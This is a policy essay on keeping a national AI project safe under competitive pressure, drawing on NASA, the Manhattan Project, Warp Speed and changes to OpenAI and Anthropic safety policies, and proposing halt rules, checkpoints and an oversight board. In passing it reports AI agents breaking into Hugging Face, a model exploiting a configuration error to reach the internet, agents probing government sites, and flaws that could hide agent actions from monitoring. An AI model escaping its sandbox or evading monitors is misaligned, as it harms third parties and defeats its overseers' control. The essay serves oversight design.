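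Their own charts made that harder. The engineers showed NASA the temperatures of the flights with damaged O-rings, which included warm days as well as cold ones. They left out the flights with no damage. Before *Challenger*, engineers had inspected the main booster joints from 23 flights and found heat damage or leaks in seven. All four flights below 65 °F were among the seven, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven would have been

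(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (23 × 22 × 21 × 20) ≈ 1 in 250.

The engineers had the data for a much stronger case but not the time to assemble it. An AI project could avoid this by recording every test in one place, whether the model passed or failed, so that staff do not have to search for the pattern the night before a decision.

The damage on earlier flights should have been enough to ground the shuttle, even without statistics, because the design did not allow for such damage. NASA studied each case, decided that the remaining margin was acceptable and kept flying. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. The same could happen in an AI project if staff find that a new model sometimes leaves its sandbox and approve it because the last model did too. A project can check its own records for this by counting the faults that managers reclassified as acceptable after they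 occurred, and how many of those were fixed.

### Programmes that kept to their standards

After the Apollo fire, NASA launched no astronauts for more than 20 months. Engineers replaced most of the flammable material, mixed nitrogen into the cabin's air on the launch pad and designed a hatch that opened in seconds. NASA meanwhile kept testing its rockets without crews, and still landed on the Moon in July 1969, five months before Kennedy's deadline.

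Three deaths and inquiries in Congress made it politically impossible to carry on as before. NASA also had almost three years left to meet its deadline, and could stop the most dangerous activity without stopping everything. Its managers could not have known when they began their pause that the Soviet Union would also suspend crewed flights, which it did until October 1968 after the cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died in the crash of *Soyuz 1* in April 1967. An AI project can copy the partial stop, for example by barring a new model from research on its successor while testers continue to study it. But it should not rely on an accident to create the political will to do so, since its first serious accident might be a loss of control. The caution that follows an accident may also fade. After rebuilding Apollo, NASA went on to lose the shuttle *Challenger*, and in 2003 it lost a second shuttle,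 *Columbia*, after years of treating damage from falling foam as acceptable.

In the Manhattan Project, a cautious reactor design ended up saving time. Engineers at DuPont, the chemical company that built the Hanford plutonium reactors, insisted on 2,004 fuel channels, although physicists had calculated that 1,500 would be enough. The physicists complained about the delay. When the first reactor started in September 1944, an unexpected by-product absorbed so many neutrons that the reactor shut down. It reached full power only because DuPont had provided the extra channels.

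Operation Warp Speed is a more useful example for a national AI project, because its safety standards held before anything had gone wrong. The Trump administration launched the programme in May 2020 to produce vaccines against COVID-19. It saved time mainly by paying for factories and doses before anyone knew which vaccines would work. If a vaccine failed, the government would lose money, but nobody outside a trial would have taken it.

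In June 2020 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that a Covid-19 vaccine would have to be at least 50 per cent effective. That autumn the agency decided to require a median of two months' follow-up after the last dose, which in practice ruled out authorisation before the election on 3 November. Trump called the plan political, and the White House held up the guidance that set out the requirement. FDA officials put the requirement into briefing papers for their outside advisers anyway, and the White House gave way on 6 October. Pfizer and BioNTech announced their results on 9 November, and the FDA authorised their vaccine on 11 December.

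When Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020, before large trials, the FDA did not lower its own standard for vaccines. It was less firm about treatments. In March it relied on weak evidence to authorise hydroxychloroquine, which Trump was promoting, and it withdrew the authorisation in June. In August its commissioner overstated the benefits of plasma from recovered patients and apologised the next day. The president and the agency were the same in all three cases, so neither can explain why the FDA kept its vaccine standard.

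The vaccines had several safeguards that the treatments lacked. The FDA had set a numerical standard before the results came in, so any attempt to lower it would have been obvious. Boards independent of the companies monitored the trial data, and in September nine vaccine makers publicly promised not to seek approval without proper evidence. Caution also served the programme's goal, because a vaccine that people distrusted would not have ended the pandemic. Warp Speed also backed six vaccines, so when AstraZeneca's American trial stopped for more than six weeks after a volunteer fell ill, the others continued.

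A national AI project could adopt fixed standards and independent reviewers. Its leaders would see caution as part of their goal only if they believed a misaligned system could hurt their own side. The hardest feature to copy from a vaccine programme would be the freedom to stop one vaccine while others went ahead. If the project had merged everything into one line of models, stopping that line would stop the whole programme. It could avoid this by keeping two or three teams on different designs, but it would lose some of the speed that centralisation was supposed to bring.

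### Where the nuclear comparison fails

American officials encourage the comparison between AI and the atomic bomb. Gibbons (2026) notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that in February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons thinks analysts have paid too little attention to what the comparison implies about command and control and safety.

Gibbons finds the comparison with nuclear weapons partly helpful for thinking about command. A US president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide almost alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions. Both cases show the danger of giving one person this much responsibility. But a released model does its damage later, through the people who misuse it, rather than directly as a nuclear weapon does. Governments have never had to decide whether to give the public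 a nuclear weapon. A national project might keep its best models secret, which would make them more like nuclear weapons in this respect, but it could also leave the president with the final decision over both.

Adam Tooze points out in Caixin's *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* (2026) that AI, unlike the atomic bomb, came out of the private sector, from the commercial logic behind search engines and advertising. He thinks the comparison with Los Alamos makes the present situation look both urgent and reassuringly well organised. The South China Morning Post similarly criticises the Genesis Mission. In its view, the American state owned the bomb project outright but is now a tenant of the technology companies. A government that depends on companies for its models and engineers may find it harder to enforce a safety rule than Groves would have.

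Lawfare expects AGI to be useful across many fields, like earlier general-purpose technologies, and disputes the idea that it would be a "wonder weapon" that wins the contest simply by existing. If Lawfare is right, arriving six months late would do much less harm than the race's advocates fear, and a project would have much less reason to cut corners. If automated research instead gives the leader a decisive advantage, the wartime comparison is closer to the truth. Nobody has settled this question, so a project's leaders should not treat a decisive advantage as a fact when they ask staff to accept more risk.

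According to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), American nuclear researchers devised the first formal methods of risk analysis while competing with the Soviet Union, and those methods became the model for judging other dangerous systems. People who cite the nuclear race to justify haste leave this out, and the paper argues that a supposed AI race with China now serves as an excuse to abandon those methods. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) draw a more practical lesson from eight decades of nuclear policy, that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than designing international agreements.

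For people inside a project, the most important difference may be when the danger begins. A bomb on a test tower does nothing until somebody fires it, and a shuttle is safe until launch, so engineers know which decision they need to influence. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that an AI system could cause a catastrophe during training or while only its developers are using it. It might copy its weights to other computers, or speed up research until people can no longer follow it. The most important decision could be a routine one, such as giving a model wider permissions, and staff might not think to hold a meeting about it.

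## What happened when competition tested safety promises in 2025 and 2026

AI companies are a closer comparison than bomb-makers or rocket engineers because they build the same kind of system a national AI project would. Several had also promised in writing that if a model became able to do something especially dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon, they would stop until they had stronger safeguards. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. By early 2026, 11 other companies had adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund.

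OpenAI and Anthropic both later changed what they would do if competitors were less careful. Both companies were preparing for that possibility, and neither claimed that a competitor had already forced it to act.

### OpenAI's exception for a careless rival

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three dangerous abilities: helping to make biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and improving AI itself. OpenAI promises not to release a model at the High threshold until it has built sufficient safeguards. A model at the Critical threshold needs safeguards during development too, and OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has worked out what they should be. One sign of Critical self-improvement is a model that lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps this up for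 several months. A national project would probably want that speed-up badly, but under this rule it would have to stop on reaching it until it had specified the safeguards.

In April 2025 OpenAI added an exception that lets it "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that an adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment, stay more careful than the other developer and share information to prove it. OpenAI reasoned that a careless release elsewhere could raise the danger for everyone and limit how much its own safeguards could reduce that danger. Fortune (2025) reported that the provision drew criticism.

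The conditions would keep two companies from taking turns weakening their safeguards, because each would have to stay more careful than the other. But both could still lower their safeguards almost to the level of the least careful developer in the world. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99 in 100 attempts at misuse and a rival's stopped 50. OpenAI could let its safeguards weaken until they stopped only 60 and still be more careful than the rival. Only OpenAI's own judgement about the overall risk would prevent a cut that large.

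That judgement is easier to defend for misuse than for loss of control. Someone who wants help with a weapon can go to the rival's unguarded model, so strict safeguards on a second model may prevent little harm. A misaligned model is dangerous whatever other models exist. Suppose a rival's system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a project's own system, with relaxed safeguards, has a 5 per cent chance. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is

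1 − 0.90 × 0.95 = 14.5 per cent.

The second system adds 4.5 percentage points, nearly its full 5. A project that worries mainly about alignment therefore has a much weaker excuse for lowering its standards when a rival's are lower.

OpenAI's promise to halt at the Critical threshold came close to a test in July 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The threshold's definition is open to argument because it depends on phrases such as "hardened targets". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several outside experts thought the incident might have crossed the threshold, and that OpenAI had not said by the end of the month whether it agreed. By then OpenAI had already shut down the unreleased model involved and restricted access to it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had also forced the company to pause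 training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic had made a more explicit promise. In May 2025 it was preparing to introduce its ASL-3 safeguards, which protect against people with basic scientific training who want to make weapons of mass destruction, and against most would-be thieves of the model other than determined states. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) says that if a model in training turns out to need this protection before the company has it, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

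Anthropic's promise always had an exception, which the company widened in 2024. In 2026 the company replaced the general promise with a much narrower one. The first row of this table is based on Williams and Freund, and the other rows are based on the policies themselves.

| Version | When Anthropic promised to stop | When it could go ahead anyway |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | If it lacked the safeguards its models required | In an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe |
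| October 2024 to May 2025 | The same | If another developer had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so put the world at serious risk |
| February 2026 | If it had a significant lead and could not show that catastrophic risk was contained, or if all its close competitors could show this and it had not yet matched them | In any other situation |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the February change as a collective action problem. It argues that if Anthropic paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It concedes that this situation has "not yet arisen", but considers it likely enough to prepare for. The new policy lists Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry and adds that "we cannot commit to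 following them unilaterally". An Anthropic executive told TIME, in a remark that Semafor quotes, that it made no sense to make such commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons when it announced the new policy. It said its thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies ended. It also said that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements, such as security against the most capable states, which RAND had judged "currently not possible".

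As Williams and Freund explain, the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a higher threshold, because crossing one would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. If it had found that the model could, it would have had to publish a written case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. It admitted that ruling out this ability was becoming harder and needed more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later, as its models were getting close to the threshold, Anthropic replaced it with a higher one, a model able to compress two years of AI progress into one, and no longer promised the written case. It had meanwhile published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it had not stopped analysing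 the danger.

Anthropic had made smaller changes of this kind in the spring of 2025. In March it dropped a commitment to define the tests for its next level of safeguards before building models that needed the current level. In May, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had released Claude 4 Opus without meeting requirements it had once promised. That month Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, arguing that the few employees able to steal a model did not add much risk. Each change had a plausible reason, but a project's overseers should notice when a series of reasonable revisions all loosen requirements that are about to apply.

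Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It had activated ASL-3 in May 2025 as a precaution, without proof that its models were dangerous enough to need it, and found the burden reasonable. It says the old policy led it to develop better filters for dangerous requests. The 2026 policy adds regular public risk reports, and in April Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that the company consults on safety, the power to request external reviews of those reports. That month it also clarified that it can still pause whenever it sees fit. In July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) was at version 3.4 and still did not commit the company to following the industry-wide recommendations if other developers did not.

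Critics focused more on what Anthropic had dropped than on what it had kept. The Wall Street Journal reported that competitive pressure had led the company to weaken its safety commitments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi considers this account oversimplified but not wrong. Many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments, and some concluded that such commitments from any laboratory were worthless. They also asked why any other company should make a promise that Anthropic could not.

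Williams and Freund were at first hostile to the change but became more favourable. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer a company that admits this to one that keeps the promise and later uses the exception. They also see a loss, because a pause would have shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and governments might have acted. A report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies going ahead would have much less effect.

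Anthropic promises to delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", and this condition is the most revealing part of the promise for a national project. It turns Aschenbrenner's plan, in which the leader uses part of its lead to work on safety, into a written commitment. The commitment is weakest in a close race, because a project with a three-month lead could decide that three months was not significant and continue without violating it.

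### Washington drops one order and restricts models anyway

The US government gave way to the same pressure at least once. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. According to Axios, the disclosure pushed the Trump administration into acting as a gatekeeper. In May the White House had an order ready on reviewing models before release, but withdrew it hours before the signing, citing China. Another order followed in June, and a framework for voluntary cooperation in August.

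In the meantime, officials restricted individual models. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 18 days in June to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials decided that it had capabilities like those that led to the action against Anthropic. Nolan describes a policy with few rules and little transparency. A company that has seen this may not feel free to refuse a voluntary review, which helps explain why Conner calls the government's framework de facto licensing.

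The administration feared that a general rule would help China, but it held back the most capable American models once it had seen what they could do. The restrictions also show that a short delay need not be ruinous, since Anthropic's Fable 5.2 led Raschka's index by December. This is limited evidence, because Anthropic could continue its research while it could not sell the models. A national project that paused research for safety reasons would give up more.

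Reviews before release would also do little to restrain a national project, which might keep its best model secret and use it for months to design the next one without triggering a review.

### The companies ask for help in slowing down

In June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. It disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of its code and warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

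On 28 July employees of several competing companies made a similar request in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had more than 1,200 signatures the next day, according to Nolan. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. In a copy of the list that akrolsmir saved on the first day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026), 267 of the 1,134 signatories, nearly one in four, were anonymous, even though senior executives supported the statement.

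The signatories wanted Washington to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to slow automated AI development deliberately, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted only the option of a pause. According to their statement, quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, "each company—and country—is under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. A company that slowed down would risk losing ground to less careful competitors and could not be sure that they had slowed down too. Government-backed checks could address both problems by applying the same rules to everyone at the same time.

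Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which checks would not be enough without penalties. If the signatories mean what they wrote, it is closer to Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, and better checks might be enough. We can't tell from the signatures which description is better, because an employee may favour a slowdown that the company's investors would resist.

The claim that nobody can slow down alone is also stronger than the evidence supports. OpenAI paused training after its July incident, and Anthropic had held back Mythos in the spring. A company can evidently slow down alone when the danger is obvious and the delay seems likely to be short. Promising an open-ended pause on ambiguous evidence is much harder, and Anthropic withdrew that promise. The claim is also convenient for the companies, which can blame their decision to continue on the lack of an international system. That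 doesn't make the argument wrong, but an outsider should give more weight to what the companies do to help build that system.

Altman said the day after publication that he had discussed the need to pace AI development with White House officials. The first public support from politicians came from outside the administration. Gottheimer, a congressman from New Jersey, backed the letter on 4 August and called for mandatory rules in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). On 3 September, the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called the summer's incidents a "warning shot" and urged the laboratories to pace their work together in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026).

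The administration's August framework dealt with American companies. In October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, whose tasks include keeping America in the lead. Members of Congress had proposed several bills by early December, but none had become law. None of these steps created the international tools the signatories had asked for. A government can review its own companies' models without slowing the race, and Washington had gone much further towards such reviews than towards an agreement with China.

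### Which pressures a state project would keep

These cases are few, and in none of them did a company reach one of its thresholds and then have to choose between a long pause and a broken promise. OpenAI and Anthropic changed their policies before that could happen. Their actions show how organisations treat a promise they expect to become hard to keep. The companies gave up safeguards they had not yet built more readily than ones already in use, and companies and officials became more cautious after a model had done something alarming. A national project could therefore expect better compliance with a safeguard it puts into operation early, while doing so is easy, than with a promise to build one later.

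A state project would not need to win customers or raise money from investors, and if it had absorbed the leading American companies, no domestic competitor could overtake it during a pause. But a president might still hesitate to announce that the most advanced systems were unsafe if the news could cause a stock market crash. Axios estimates that roughly 40 per cent of the market is tied to expectations about AI.

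A state could also meet some requirements that Anthropic found impossible. Its intelligence agencies could help protect model weights from foreign spies, and it could pay for security that would bankrupt a private company. It would therefore have no good reason to drop a security standard because nobody can meet it alone. But better security would not make alignment easier, and more money would not resolve ambiguous test results.

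A national project would still have a foreign rival, which officials would probably fear more than companies fear each other. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher who signed "Pacing the Frontier", compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. The project's managers would also have the same incentive as Anthropic not to find that a model had crossed a threshold. They could easily persuade themselves that safety required their side to stay ahead, which was Anthropic's main argument against pausing alone.

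A secret project would not face the public scrutiny that helped restrain the companies. Anthropic promises to publish each new version of its policy and list the changes, so outsiders could see that a footnote had widened an exception or that a threshold had moved, and criticise the company by name. Officials could rewrite a classified policy without disclosing the changes or facing outside criticism, and employees who objected could not safely sign a public letter.

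Secrecy would also make an exception like OpenAI's harder to use honestly. OpenAI has to confirm that a competitor has released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, and outsiders can test a released model. A state project would often have to judge a foreign system that nobody outside the rival programme had seen. If it insisted on proof, it could almost never use the exception, but if it accepted an intelligence assessment, a mistaken report could lead it to lower its standards.

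## Stopping rules and oversight inside the project

A secret national project would have few outside critics, so it would need staff with enough information to notice danger and enough authority to stop work. Hastings-Woodhouse, who interviewed experts in AI safety and governance, offers the most detailed design for this, with rules borrowed from nuclear power, aviation and manufacturing. No government has tried the design, although other industries have used some of its parts.

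### Reports that managers cannot delay

Technical teams usually see a dangerous ability first. Hastings-Woodhouse would make them report to the project's leaders every quarter, whenever effective compute grows by a set factor, and whenever a model shows an ability on a fixed list. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms, so a run with algorithms twice as efficient counts as twice as large. In 2025, OpenAI's policy required new tests at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase.

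The growth trigger matters most when progress speeds up. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it doubles every 3.6 months, so the quarterly report usually comes first. If automated research raises growth to a thousandfold a year, the doubling time falls to about five weeks, and compute would double at least twice between reports if a team reported only quarterly.

Every report would go to the board, senior officials, the internal auditors and a team that estimates risk, so one manager could not easily withhold bad news. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system the US government set up in 1959 to rush warnings to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

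Developers who wanted to report less often could understate how much their algorithms had improved, because algorithmic efficiency is harder to verify than a count of chips and depends on judgement. Auditors could detect this by checking whether their own estimates were consistently higher. Another weakness is that the list of abilities covers only what somebody has thought of. Before July 2026, probably few developers would have listed the ability of hundreds of isolated agents to find a way to cooperate.

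### The gap between reporting and stopping

A stopping threshold has to be well above the reporting threshold, or the warning will come too late. Suppose a project must report when a model can complete hacking tasks that take an expert 20 hours, and must stop when it can complete 40-hour tasks. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, the report should come 3.6 months before the stop. But if staff run the test only once a quarter, they could notice up to three months late, leaving them 18 days. Reporting at 10 hours would give them at least four months.

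Hastings-Woodhouse found the companies' thresholds too vague to copy. Anthropic had not yet defined the abilities that would put a model in its next safety level, and xAI had named its tests but not the scores that would trigger a response. Many tests also measured skills far short of anything catastrophic. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to develop "limit evals", which would be expensive but would test directly for abilities that could cause large-scale damage, such as guiding an amateur through every step of making a biological weapon. If the project finds that it cannot develop reliable tests in time, Hastings-Woodhouse would treat that as a reason to pause.

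Managers under pressure would be tempted to revise a threshold after seeing a result, much as Anthropic replaced its threshold for automated research when its models were getting close to it. To prevent this, the project could apply revisions only to models whose training had not yet begun. It could also keep a public or classified log of the date of each revision and the latest test scores at the time, so that overseers could see whether managers were changing the rules to suit the model.

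### Halts that junior staff can start

In the design, any member of the technical staff could stop a training run at once by calling a designated colleague, who would carry out the order without anyone else's approval. Senior staff would take turns answering these calls and would not interact with the model during their turn, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The person who called the halt would have about an hour to justify it to the auditors and the risk team. If they found the concern credible, it would reach the board and a senior official within several more hours. Longer halts would need approval from more senior people, and the board would make the final decision on whether to resume.

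Toyota gives its production workers a similar power. Any of them can pull a cord to stop the line if they suspect a fault. Airlines began training junior crew to challenge their captains after several fatal accidents in the 1970s.

Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that someone could use a halt to sabotage the project. Honest mistakes would probably be more common, and the training time lost to them depends on how fast reviewers work. If 1,000 people each raised one false alarm every ten years, the project would have 100 halts a year. It would lose about 1 per cent of its training time if each halt lasted an hour, and more than a quarter if each lasted a day. A project that feared sabotage could instead let staff request a halt and require reviewers to answer quickly, but this would fail if the danger developed faster than the review.

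OpenAI's second training pause of 2026 suggests that resuming training needs closer supervision than pausing it. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company stopped training its most capable models in September after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes the company's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, less than a week after announcing the pause.

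The repairs may have been adequate, but OpenAI alone decided that they were, and it disclosed the restart only on 23 October. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found other flaws, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that on 29 October, four weeks after training had resumed, 20 House Democrats wrote to ask OpenAI to keep the pause in place until it had independent oversight.

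Under Hastings-Woodhouse's design, staff could resume work only after a supermajority of the board accepted their safety case. Reviewers would need to be wary of quick patches, which can teach a model to hide a behaviour without removing its cause.

If reviewers lift every halt, they may be dismissing genuine alarms, but only a long run of lifted halts is a warning sign. If one alarm in 20 is genuine, there is a 36 per cent chance that 20 in a row are all false, but less than a 5 per cent chance that 60 in a row are. A year without any halts should also worry the auditors, because staff may be afraid to start one.

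### Four checkpoints and a safety case at each

Some dangers build up slowly without setting off an alarm, so the project would need the board's approval at four checkpoints in the life of each model. In pre-training, the long first stage, a model learns from a huge body of data. Post-training then shapes its behaviour and skills.

| Checkpoint | What the board approves | How staff might get round it |
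|---|---|---|
| Before pre-training | The plan for the training run | Describe a new run as the continuation of an old one |
| After pre-training | The start of post-training | Begin post-training early and call it testing |
| Before internal use | Each purpose for which staff may use the model | Get approval for safety research, then use the model for other work |
| Before wider permissions | Access to more systems, data or computing power | Split one large change into many small ones |

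At each checkpoint, the technical team has to show that the next step is safe, and if it cannot, the project does not proceed. This rule is modelled on nuclear licensing. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires designers to show that a large meltdown should happen less than once in 10,000 years. It also requires an emergency plan before a plant can operate, and Hastings-Woodhouse wants every AI safety case to include an emergency plan too.

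The board would have to choose its own limits for AI, and it should add up the risks it accepts. A project that took three models a year through four checkpoints would need 12 approvals. If each carried a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one in a year would be

1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11 per cent.

A board that judged each request separately could approve more total risk than any of its members would have accepted. An annual limit on total risk would prevent this, as long as the board did not raise the limit once the project reached it.

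Political pressure would probably weaken the board's standard of proof before it removed the board's vote. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI why it had deployed Astra despite acknowledging that the model would be harder to monitor and more prone to try to evade monitoring. OpenAI deployed it only weeks after its agents had attacked other companies. OpenAI may have had good reasons, but a project's board should hear such reasons before deployment and be free to reject them. Managers who announce the date of the next training run before the board has voted already expect it to agree.

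### A board that can refuse

Hastings-Woodhouse wants a board of civilians with technical expertise and the same access to data centres, information and staff as the contractors on site. It would rule on whether a step was technically safe and leave others to decide how the government should use its AI or negotiate with rivals. In practice, its members would struggle to ignore rivals completely when deciding how much risk to accept.

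The design models the board's membership on that of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons facilities. The president appoints up to five members with the Senate's consent. The law requires all of them to be respected experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three may belong to the same party. But the nuclear board can only advise the department. The department must give the board's members access to its facilities and respond to their recommendations, but it can reject any recommendation after responding to it.

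Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give a five-member AI board power similar to that of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which also has five members and makes decisions that bind the nuclear industry. A simple majority could approve reversible decisions, such as adopting a new test, but the board would need a supermajority to let staff use a new model or resume training. Hastings-Woodhouse does not say how large the supermajority would be. If it were four votes out of five, and no party could hold more than three seats, no party could approve a risky step alone, and any two members could block it.

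A regulator with binding powers may not use them. In November 2001, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio by the end of the year so that inspectors could look for cracks. Their managers let the owner run it until mid-February instead. Workers then discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving less than a centimetre of lining to hold in the pressure. The Commission's inspector general concluded that the wish to spare the owner expense had strongly influenced the decision, but the chairman disputed this conclusion.

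Even if a president could not override a board for AI, few people are qualified to sit on it. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk, and suggests recruiting members from organisations such as METR, Redwood Research and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the same survey, familiarity with these concepts strongly predicted how experts perceived the risk, so a president could influence the board's view of the risk by choosing among candidates who all met the formal requirements.

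The Commission also has nearly 3,000 employees. A five-person board without a staff would depend on summaries from the teams seeking its approval. If the board never orders its own tests or refuses a request, its approval is probably a formality.

### Keeping risk estimates away from the people who manage risk

The board would also need risk estimates from people who do not have to meet the project's deadlines. At every checkpoint, a risk monitoring team would estimate the probability of outcomes such as loss of control and forecast the risk several steps ahead. The board and the project's leaders would then decide whether to accept the risk.

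Estimating a risk is a factual question, but deciding whether to accept it also requires a judgement about what the benefits are worth. A manager who does both may come to see a risk as small because reducing it would be expensive. A 1983 report by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, urged agencies dealing with hazardous chemicals to keep the two tasks distinct. It did not recommend separate staff, because the two groups might stop talking to each other. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks geopolitical pressure would distort estimates enough to justify separate teams, and suggests weekly meetings to keep them in touch. The office that estimates the rival's progress needs to be separate from the builders for the same reason.

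The risk team could still learn which estimates are welcome. If the risk limit for each approval is 1 per cent and the team's estimates keep coming out at 0.8 or 0.9, it is probably working backwards from the limit. Auditors can check the team's forecasts of smaller failures, since nobody can check a forecast of catastrophe in time to correct it.

Another team, the auditors, would check that staff followed the rules and look for ways the safeguards might only appear to work. Government departments already have inspectors general, but these offices seldom have the technical knowledge to do this. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general, like the one Congress created to oversee the reconstruction of Afghanistan.

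### Dissent that ends in a decision

A researcher may worry about something that no test or threshold covers. Several government agencies have channels for dissent, but leaders at some of them have little obligation to respond. Two OpenAI employees raised such a worry with executives months before the Hugging Face break-in, according to the House Democrats' letter, which cites The New York Times. They said the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that slower tests would delay the models' release.

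Hastings-Woodhouse wants a procedure that must resolve the disagreement, modelled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process for differing professional opinions. An employee who thinks, for example, that a plant's safety system might fail can put the case to a panel of three, ideally experts from outside the employee's chain of command. The employee can appeal the outcome. In an AI project, auditors could sit on the panel, and a representative could argue the case to keep the employee anonymous, though colleagues in a small team could guess who had raised the problem.

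American law only partly protects people who raise concerns inside the project. The Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal whistleblowers' complaints, has called the law's coverage of employees who use a dissent channel "untested". The law protects contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", but an AI researcher might find that hard to prove because experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and when it might happen. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

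### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 it emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Mikita Balesni worked with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, and Jasmine Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

OpenAI said it fired three safety researchers over a breach of trust. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes its statement that they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no details. The company reportedly checked their personal phones and found they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three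 Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), it suspected them of leaking model designs. Police had recently arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging a room where executives met.

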